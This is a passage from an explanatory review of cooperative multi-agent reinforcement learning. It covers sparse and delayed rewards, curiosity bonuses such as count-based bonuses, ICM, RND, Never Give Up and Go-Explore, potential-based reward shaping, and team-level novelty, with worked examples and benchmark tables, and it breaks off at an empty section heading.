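# Learning to cooperate when rewards are rare and late: curiosity bonuses and credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

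## What makes rare and late rewards hard to learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being given the right answers. The agent acts in its surroundings, called the environment, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in the same environment, usually from a team reward, a single number that every member receives for what they achieve together. Typical teams include warehouse robots and the players on one side of a simulated football match.

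Teams of agents learn best when rewards are frequent and immediate. In many tasks, rewards are rare or come long after the actions that earned them, and two families of methods address this problem. Curiosity bonuses give agents extra reward for exploring until they find the task's reward. Credit assignment methods identify which past actions, by which agents, produced that reward.

The two-plate example shows why both exist. Two robots move on a 10-by-10 grid, where each has its own plate. If both stand on their plates at the same step, the team receives a reward of 1, but only 40 steps later. There are no other rewards. Suppose the robots wander, so that their positions are random and independent. Each robot is then on its plate in 1 step out of 100, and both are on their plates in 1 step out of 10,000. With a third robot and plate, all three would be on their plates in 1 step out of a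 million.

### States, returns and policies

At each step, the environment is in some state. In the example, the state consists of the positions of both robots and a countdown to any reward already on its way. An agent receives an observation, the part of the state it can see, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives out a reward, most often zero. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of taking action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters, θ.

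An agent that chased only the next reward would never walk towards a plate. Its objective is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the standard definition:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward counts. At 0.99, the agent looks ahead roughly 100 steps. A reward of 1 that is 40 steps away then counts as 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, but at 400 steps it counts as only 0.018. Raising the discount to 0.999 would bring it back to 0.67, but every return would then include hundreds more steps of unrelated events, making it a noisier measure of any one action.

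The value function V(s) is the average return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

Policy gradient methods use these quantities to change the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then updates the parameters:

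θ ← θ + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The update raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. (The exact derivation has an extra discount factor, γᵗ, which common implementations drop.) The method is noisy because a single episode can go well or badly by luck. Subtracting V(sₜ) from the return Gₜ removes much of this noise without changing the average update, and the result is an estimate of the advantage. Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together.

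### One reward for a whole team

The usual formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action (the actions of all agents together), a single reward function R(s, **a**) of the state and the joint action, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and a horizon or a discount. The problem is cooperative because the agents share one reward function, and it is hard because each agent must act on only what it has seen itself. One observation is seldom enough, so an agent's policy depends on its action history, the sequence of its observations and actions up to that step.

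As a result, the number of policies grows very quickly. Suppose each robot has five actions and can observe only "on my plate" or "not on my plate". Over five steps there are 2⁵ = 32 possible observation sequences, so by Amato's count each robot has 5³² policies, about 2 × 10²², and the pair has about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The reward in the example takes 40 steps to arrive, not five. In the worst case, the time needed to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time. No practical method searches for the guaranteed optimum.

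The problem is manageable because training often happens in a simulator, where the designer can provide information that the agents won't have when they act. Centralised training with decentralised execution lets the learning algorithm use everything, including the true state and every agent's action history, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's history. Two kinds of method dominate. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains one shared critic on information about the whole team and uses its estimates to improve each agent's separate policy. Value factorisation learns a Q-value for each agent and combines these into a team value in a way that lets each agent pick its own best action without consulting the others.

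### Rare rewards and late rewards

A shared critic or a factorised value helps little if the agents never receive a reward. Rewards can be hard to learn from because they are sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, so random behaviour seldom or never reaches them. They can also be delayed, arriving many steps after the actions that caused them. An episodic reward, which comes only when the episode ends, is the extreme case of delay. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confounds sparsity and delay. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still does this, introducing its problem as sparse rewards but then describing a problem of delay, in which many step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome.

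The two-plate example can show the effects of rare and late rewards separately. Without the delay, the reward comes the moment both robots stand on their plates, so it is sparse but not late. If the robots' positions are random and independent, about one in every hundred 100-step episodes contains a reward. In the other ninety-nine, every return is zero, so REINFORCE multiplies every term of its update by zero and the policy doesn't change. A critic trained on those episodes correctly learns to predict zero everywhere. Better credit assignment can't help, because there is no reward in those episodes to assign credit for. The robots need to explore, so that they reach unfamiliar joint positions more often than they would by chance.

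If the delay is restored but each robot starts beside its plate, the robots meet the condition in most episodes, and finding the reward is no longer a problem. Suppose they stand on their plates at step 100 and the reward arrives at step 140. REINFORCE then strengthens about 280 choices, 140 for each robot, although about 80 of them came after the condition was met and could not have affected the reward. It also gives these later choices the most weight. A move towards the plate at step 60 gets a return of 0.45, the decisive move at step 100 gets 0.67, and an aimless move at step 139 gets 0.99.

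Over very many episodes the errors cancel, because aimless moves are just as common in episodes that fail. An accurate critic would remove them much sooner. Its estimate would jump from a low value to 0.67 when both robots landed on their plates, then rise smoothly until the reward arrived. The moves that brought the robots there would therefore get the advantage, and the later shuffling would get none. But the critic has to learn this from the same late rewards, and it needs the right inputs, because one robot's action history shows only that its own plate was occupied. Working out which earlier steps produced the reward is called temporal credit assignment.

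A team reward adds the problem of agent credit assignment, which is working out which team members produced the reward. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give an example with no delay. Two agents gather resources on a grid, and each item is worth +1 to both. One agent sees an item and walks away from it in the same step that its partner picks up another. Because the reward is positive, learning reinforces the first agent's move away from the item.

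Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delay. In the first, the steps between an action and its reward also matter. In their key-to-door task, for example, an agent must pick up a key that opens a door much later, and the key is useless if the agent never reaches the door. In the second, the outcome is already settled and only the reward is late, as with the 40 steps of the two-plate example. The agent then has to ignore everything in between, which is a problem for the many methods that treat closeness in time as a sign of causation.

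When an agent fails to learn, it can be hard to tell whether exploration or credit assignment is to blame. Pignatelli and colleagues propose a sensible test: if the agent's recorded experience already holds enough successful episodes and the policy still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. They list how many successes are enough as an open question, but standard algorithms seem to need a good number. Their survey cites several studies in which these algorithms learned poorly from a few isolated successes and improved greatly when the experimenters replayed those successes more often.

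*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses mathematically how much each difficulty slows learning in one very simple task. A single agent, trained with REINFORCE, chooses a series of velocities and tries to finish on a target. Apart from a small penalty for effort, its reward depends only on where it ends up. The reward is high close to the target and falls off so steeply that it is practically zero further out. It is thus rare in space and late in time, and the two properties can vary separately.

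Rare rewards slowed learning much more than late ones did. Learning time grows roughly as e to the power d²/2, divided by d², where d is the agent's starting error in units of the target's effective size. Going from an error of four to an error of six multiplies learning time by several thousand. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps made no difference to how long the agent took to learn to reach the target. A longer series only added a fairly quick later phase, in which an agent that already reached the target learned to take a straighter path. When Vastola and Rajan let the agent explore widely while it was far from the target and less as it came closer, learning time grew cubically with distance instead of exponentially.

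This is strong support for treating sparse rewards as a problem of exploration, but much weaker evidence that delay does little harm, because the model leaves out most of what makes delay harmful. Every velocity in the model contributes to the end point, so there are no irrelevant steps to ignore. The mathematics also assumes small updates averaged over a great many episodes, which removes the noise from learning, and noise is the main harm that a late reward does. The model also has only one agent. Vastola and Rajan claim only that their setting makes such questions easier to study, and they expect other factors to matter in realistic tasks, where an agent's actions change what happens next.

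### Teammates that are learning too

Adding a second agent creates another difficulty. Single-agent theory assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, so the same action in the same state always has the same chances of the same results. But an agent's teammates are part of its environment, and they change as they learn. This problem is called non-stationarity, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal et al., 2017) also mentions the name "moving target problem".

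In the two-plate example, while the second robot wanders at random, a step that the first robot spends on its plate has a 1 in 100 chance of earning 0.67 in discounted reward, so its expected value is 0.0067. Once the second robot has learned to wait on its own plate, the same step is worth 0.67, a hundred times as much, even though the first robot's behavior hasn't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the objective environment both stay fixed.

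Until a reward arrives, REINFORCE changes neither robot, so each is a stable part of the other's environment. The trouble begins with the first update, when that stability ends. At first, a robot also gains little from going to its plate unless its partner goes too, and the partner is in the same position. Either robot might try its plate, find it nearly worthless, and stop going just as the other starts to learn to go.

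Stored experience also becomes misleading as teammates learn. Many algorithms reduce the number of new trials they need by storing past episodes in a buffer and learning from them repeatedly. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) points out that old data reflect the teammates' old policies. For example, suppose a robot stood on its plate and got no reward because its partner was elsewhere. Replaying that episode still teaches the robot that plates are worthless after the partner has learned to do its part.

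The usual proofs of convergence no longer apply when the learning target moves. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of theory and algorithms, reports that agents that learn independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, may never converge, though in practice they often do acceptably well. Centralised training helps somewhat. A critic that takes in the whole team's actions can attribute a change in the reward to the teammate whose behaviour changed, whereas an agent on its own would see only that a plate that used to give no reward now gives one. The critic must still keep up with the agents' changing policies.

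### Where researchers test these methods

Experiments on the subject often reuse a small set of simulated environments. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019) introduced the StarCraft battles. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos et al., 2020) released public versions of the foraging and warehouse tasks and compared how sparse the rewards are in four of the environments. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) added Overcooked and Pressure Plate to a common code library.

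| Environment | What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (LBF) | Collect food on a grid; an item yields only if the levels of the agents loading it add up to at least its own | Sparse, on collection |
| Multi-robot warehouse (RWARE) | Find requested shelves and carry them to workstations, seeing only a 3 by 3 patch of floor | Very sparse, on delivery |
| StarCraft challenge (SMAC) | Fight a battle, one agent per unit, against an enemy with fixed policies | Dense in its standard form |
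| SMACLite | Fight SMAC-style battles in a light Python engine that does without the StarCraft game | As in SMAC |
| SMAX | Fight simplified SMAC-style battles in a version built to run fast on graphics processors | Close to SMAC |
| Google Research Football | Play simulated football against scripted opponents | For goals, so sparse unless the designer adds more |
| Particle environments (MPE) | Steer dots on a plane, for instance to cover every landmark without collisions | Dense |
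| Overcooked | Cook and deliver soups in a cramped kitchen | Sparse, on delivery |
| Pressure Plate | Stand on plates that open rooms for teammates, until one reaches a chest | Sparse |

These environments test rarity more thoroughly than delay. In Foraging, the reward comes at the same step as the agents lift the food, so a team that fails there is more likely to have missed the reward than to have found it and failed to work out which actions earned it. In the warehouse and in Overcooked, the reward is late as well as rare, because it comes only on delivery, some time after an agent chooses a shelf or puts the first onion in the pot. In their standard forms, none of these environments delays a reward for 40 steps after the team has earned it, as happens with the two plates.

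## How does a curiosity bonus make an agent explore?

A curiosity bonus gets learning started before an agent has met any of the task's rewards. It pays the agent for something it can find straight away, namely states that are new or surprising to it. The bonus is an intrinsic reward, which means that the learning algorithm computes it, while the task supplies the extrinsic reward. The agent learns from the sum of the two:

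rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

Here rₜᵉ is the extrinsic reward at step t, rₜⁱ is the bonus, and β is the bonus weight. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that researchers typically train an agent on rₜ but measure its performance by rₜᵉ alone.

The bonus counts toward the return like any other reward, so it also raises the value of the earlier steps that led to it. A robot alone on the 10-by-10 grid of the two-plate example seldom reaches a far corner if it explores only by taking random steps, because it mostly stays near its starting cell. Once a visit to the corner has earned a bonus, the value of the cells on the way there rises, and the robot learns to walk the whole route. From the corner, a few random steps take it to cells it has visited even less often.

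### Counting visits

On a small grid the algorithm can measure newness by counting. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, a standard bonus (with its weight) is β/√N(s). The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples. With β = 0.05, repeated visits to one cell pay as follows:

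| Visit | Bonus for this visit | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 4th | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| 25th | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| 100th | 0.005 | 0.93 |
| 10,000th | 0.0005 | 9.93 |

The bonus for a cell's hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for its first. A neighbouring cell on its fourth visit gives five times the bonus of that hundredth visit, so the policy shifts towards the neighbour. However, the bonuses from 100 visits to this one cell add up, before discounting, to nearly as much as the reward of 1 for solving the two-plate task.

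A bonus that faded faster would add up to less, but it could fade too fast. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

Counting breaks down when the state is a picture. A video-game screen rarely repeats pixel for pixel, so almost every count is zero and every screen looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns each screen x a probability ρ based on the screens so far, and they work out the probability ρ′ that the model would assign to x after one more sight of it. If the model were a true counter, there would be a count N̂ and a total n̂ such that

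ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a screen appeared 2 times in the last 100 screens. A model that only counts has ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. A new screen that closely resembles familiar ones already has a fairly high probability, which barely rises after the agent sees it once, so its pseudo-count is large and its bonus small.

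Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking up, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true visit counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong. But the method ranks states correctly by familiarity, which is most of what a bonus needs.

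### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict something and use its error as the bonus. Networks predict familiar things better than unfamiliar ones, so the error falls with experience, much as a count bonus does. Choosing what to predict is difficult. The next screen, given the current screen and the action, is a poor choice, as *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains with the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high for as long as the agent looks at the tree, even though the leaves are irrelevant to anything it does.

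Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) makes its predictions in a learned feature space instead. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, its features. An inverse model takes the features of two successive states, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action led from one to the other. Training the encoder on this guess makes it keep whatever helps to identify the action, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The bonus is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

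rₜⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a map of nine rooms where the only reward is for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it always found the vest with ICM and never found it with the same algorithm without a bonus. From 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect score in two of three runs (66%), while neither the plain algorithm nor a version that predicted pixels ever succeeded. Three runs per method are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the difference between methods is clearer. ICM also kept its perfect score at 270 steps when white noise covered 40% of the image, which badly hurt the pixel version.

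Random network distillation (RND) does without a model of the environment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f whose weights are random and never change. They train a second network, the predictor f̂, to reproduce the target's output on every observation x that the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error:

rₜⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

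The target's output is arbitrary. It is useful only because the predictor has been trained to match it on familiar observations and not on new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

RND's bonus return also continues from one game to the next. If it stopped at "game over", an agent attempting a risky jump could lose all its future bonuses, and would become too cautious. The extrinsic return does stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die, and repeat. Burda and colleagues therefore learn two value functions, one for each kind of reward, and add them.

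It is less clear how much the choice of features matters. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. Agents that predicted random features outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games, and agents that predicted inverse-model features like ICM's did so in 75%. Predicting pixels worked badly throughout. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) sums up the study as showing that inverse-model features are the best current option. That is a strong reading, since inverse-model features beat random features in only 55% of games, though they did transfer better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

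An agent can score points in a game even when its only reward is a curiosity bonus. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces new patterns, and running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall, so looking for novelty amounts to playing well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers build their games so that seeking novelty earns points. The agent did worse than random play where points had little to do with novelty, as perhaps in Ice Hockey.

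### The noisy television

Prediction error can stay high for reasons other than novelty. The outcome may be random, or the network may lack the information or capacity to predict it. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward indefinitely from any random event. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent stops exploring to watch static.

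In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the effect of a television in a 3D maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the goal. Before they added the television, the agent never found the goal without a bonus, and with one it typically learned to reach it every time. They then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though a few agents reached the goal consistently if the run was long enough. Features like ICM's did not prevent this because they filter out noise that the agent cannot influence, such as the white noise in VizDoom, and here the agent was changing the channel.

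The same problem occurs without a television. Standard Atari tests randomly repeat the agent's previous action so that it cannot memorise a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of the random repeats, it could never be sure whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so the error never went away. It scored 400 points, while PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based, scored 2,497 with no bonus.

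RND avoids this trap because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. But the observations themselves can keep changing. Badia and colleagues built a maze in which every piece of wall changed to a random colour at each step. The agent with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, and then to step back and forth between two positions, where each step produced an image it had never seen. An agent with inverse-model features explored each maze branch by branch. Random noise that the agent could switch on would probably defeat both methods.

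### When the novelty runs out

A bonus has to fade for the task's reward to take over, but an agent can then abandon areas it hasn't finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe intrinsic reward in *Go-Explore* as "nearly always a consumable resource". In their example, an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one. It then happens to enter the eastern maze, finds plenty of bonus there, and explores all of it. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up most of the bonus on the path to it. With the count bonus, each cell visited 10,000 times gives only 0.0005, so the agent has almost no incentive to go back, and its network has probably forgotten the way. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment.

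One early remedy was a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last visited a state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) traces it to an agent that Sutton described in 1990. Ecoffet and colleagues object that if bonuses slowly return, the agent may repeat the same cycle.

Never Give Up, the method of Badia and colleagues, resets part of the novelty at the start of every episode. It stores the features f(x) of each observation in a memory that starts empty each time. To value a new observation, it finds the nearest stored neighbours fᵢ and adds up their similarities K, which are 1 for an identical state and close to 0 for a distant one:

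r_episodic = 1 / (√Σᵢ K(f(x), fᵢ) + c), where K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of features, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to a neighbour, and c and ε are both 0.001. The sum acts as a soft visit count. If ten neighbours all lie at the typical distance, each similarity is about 0.001 and the bonus is about 10. Once the memory holds an identical state, the bonus falls to about 1. In the next episode the bonus returns to about 10, however many times the agent has visited that state before.

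A lifetime factor α then scales this episodic bonus. It is RND's error, normalised so that an average observation has α = 1:

rₜⁱ = r_episodic · min{max{α, 1}, 5}

An observation that is new across all of training can thus earn up to five times as much as a familiar one. The factor never falls below 1, however familiar the observation, so the agent always has a reason to walk back through known rooms to reach the edge of what it has explored.

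Go-Explore addresses detachment more directly by keeping an archive of the states it has reached and how to reach them. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new states to the archive. Returning first also prevents what Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment, where an agent's random exploratory actions knock it off a long and precise route back.

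In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count bonus also found none, and it discovered only a fraction of the states that Go-Explore found with a fiftieth as much experience. The final Go-Explore policies succeeded in 99% of trials. This is better evidence for derailment than for detachment, since the count-bonus agent never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore also returned to states by restoring saved copies of the simulator, which a physical robot could not do.

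### Bonuses that change the task

As long as an agent receives a curiosity bonus, it is solving a different problem from the one its designer set. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a plate that gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a television beside the robot gives a constant bonus of 0.05 per step. Walking to the plate is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and watching television forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5, so the best policy for the combined reward is to stay put.

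Badia and colleagues saw something like this in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Their base agent scored 20.9 with no bonus, but −9.4 with the Never Give Up bonus and a single policy. To fix this, they trained one network on 32 bonus weights β at once, from 0 to 0.3, and used the β = 0 policy for evaluation. That brought the Pong score back to 19.6, though the Breakout score was still well below the score without a bonus.

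Bonuses for progress can go wrong in the same way. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle on a short track, where each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 per round trip. Without discounting, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

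Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus can never do this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), an arbitrary number that is usually higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle track, where γ = 1, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back now loses 3 in addition to the usual penalty of 1, so a round trip totals −2, the same as without any added reward.

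The same cancellation happens along any path. Adding up the discounted bonuses over T steps gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. In an endless episode the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, and in one that ends the designer can set the final potential to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount:

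Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The ranking of actions and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus, apart from rescaling the reward, can make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents unchanged.

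*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for common algorithms that learn a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potential Φ. Shaping therefore gives the agent a head start that is only as good as the designer's knowledge. To write a useful potential for the two plates, the designer has to know where they are. A curiosity bonus needs no such knowledge, but it depends on the agent's past visits and changes throughout training, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover it. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) notes that most intrinsic rewards have no mechanism to keep them consistent with the long-term extrinsic return.

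### Montezuma's Revenge and later work

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. These are the average scores that the main methods reached:

| Method | Average score | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | Run by Burda and colleagues |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | One run reached 6,600 |
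| Average human | 4,753 | |
| RND | 8,152 | The best run scored 17,500 and passed the first level |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 35 billion frames of play |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Restored saved game states while exploring |
| Go-Explore with extra information | 1,731,645 | Archive used the character's position, room, level and keys |

The conditions differ too much for a fair ranking. For example, most of the RND runs took about 2 billion frames, and Go-Explore's ability to restore saved states makes the game much easier to explore. The steady rise still shows that the game required better exploration. Success on one game is also weak evidence that a method works in general, and a later re-test across the Atari games was less favourable to the bonuses.

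Even the successful agents had trouble with long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the exit is behind two of the doors, so the agent has to save keys that it could use at once for points. Burda and colleagues found that RND gave too little reward for saving them. Badia and colleagues found a different problem. On this game, their most exploratory policy outscored the policy trained on extrinsic reward alone, because reaching the second level took many steps with no immediate gain. The agent had already found the points but could not trace them back to the moves that led there.

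Later single-agent work has mostly refined these ideas. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reuses *Never Give Up*'s two-part bonus in an agent designed to learn from far less experience. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the fact that RND's error does not track visits consistently, so equally familiar states can earn different bonuses. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, which allows an analysis of how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states. Nguyen and Nguyen keep ICM's bonus but learn a separate weight for each state. On small grid puzzles, they report faster and steadier learning than with a fixed weight.

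Reinforcement learning for language models has renewed interest in exploration, because the reward typically comes only at the end of an answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrinsic motivation among the ways to explore, alongside random sampling of words, tree search and ordering the training tasks by difficulty. Not all of the older formulas carry over. When a model writes text, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word, so a forward model like ICM's would have nothing to learn.

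## What should the members of a team be curious about?

Researchers designed the curiosity bonuses above for a single agent, so a state counts as new if that agent has seldom visited it. In a team, a place can be new to one member and familiar to another. A combination of places can also be new even when each place in it is familiar.

In the two-plate example, each robot has 100 cells to explore. Suppose both wander at random for 10,000 steps, and each earns a count bonus for its own position, with β = 0.05. By the end, each robot has visited every cell about 100 times, so its bonus has fallen to 0.005 everywhere, including on the plates. But the pair has 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint positions, and 10,000 random draws leave about 37% of them unvisited. The rewarded position may well be one of these, and neither robot has much incentive left to look for it because its own plate is no longer new.

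A bonus for new joint positions solves this, since an unvisited pair of cells still gives the full 0.05. But each extra robot multiplies the number of joint positions by 100, so four robots have 100 million, nearly all of them irrelevant to the task. A joint bonus is also a team reward, so a robot that stands still while the other explores new cells receives the same bonus, and learning reinforces standing still.

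### Teammates are hard to predict

Bonuses for prediction error can also keep rewarding a robot for watching its partner. Suppose each robot can see the other and has a forward model like ICM's, which receives the robot's own action but not its partner's. While the partner chooses among five moves at random, the model can predict the partner's next position correctly about one time in five, and the error stays high however long the robot watches. This is the noisy-TV problem again, with the added complication that the partner is learning. As its behavior changes, a model that has just learned to predict it goes out of date.

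Centralised training can avoid this problem, because the forward model can take the partner's action as an input. ICM's learned features might also help by filtering out the partner's movements, but they would then tend to leave out its position too, which the robots need to coordinate.

*Neighborhood curiosity-based exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) rewards agents for the prediction errors of their forward models, which are large when an agent meets a new state or a new partnership. This bonus encourages agents to explore ways to work with their neighbours, and the paper reports significant gains on the StarCraft challenge. However, the error rises both when a partner acts at random and when it does something new, so the bonus is informative only once teammates behave fairly consistently.

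### Adding individual and joint novelty

The simplest compromise is to pay for both kinds of novelty. Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives*, gave each agent a neural network with two outputs, the Mixed Curiosity Module. One output predicts the agent's own next observation, oⁿ, from its present observation and action. The other predicts the joint observation of the whole team, **o**, and also takes in the observations and actions of all teammates. The bonus for agent n is the sum of the two errors, where a hat marks a prediction:

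bonusₙ = ‖ôⁿ − oⁿ‖² + ‖**ô** − **o**‖²

They tested it on a sparse version of the navigation task from the particle environments. The agents earned a reward only when all of them were close to their landmarks at the same step. In one scenario they shared a single landmark, and in the other they had to reach two landmarks on opposite sides of the map, which is close to the two-plate example without the delay. The learning algorithm was COMA, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic. These are the final normalised rewards, where higher is better:

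| Bonus | Same landmark, 2 agents | Same landmark, 4 agents | Different landmarks, 2 agents | Different landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Own error | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Joint error | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Lowest error among the agents | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Own plus joint error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

With different landmarks, neither individual nor joint error alone helped much, and with four agents both did worse than no bonus. The combined bonus, which sums the two errors, did well in every setting, but the margins are uncertain because most scores vary by about ±0.2 and the four-agent tests had only five runs each. A second table lists the combined bonus at 0.68 instead of 0.82 for two agents with different landmarks. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it matches the four-agent score for the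 same landmark, but if it is correct, the combined bonus did not beat the lowest-error bonus.

The individual half of the bonus is also vulnerable to the noisy-teammate problem. An agent's observation in this task includes its teammates' positions, but the output that predicts this observation doesn't receive their actions. Some of the agent's "curiosity" about its own surroundings is therefore uncertainty about what its teammates will do.

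### Spreading out or staying together

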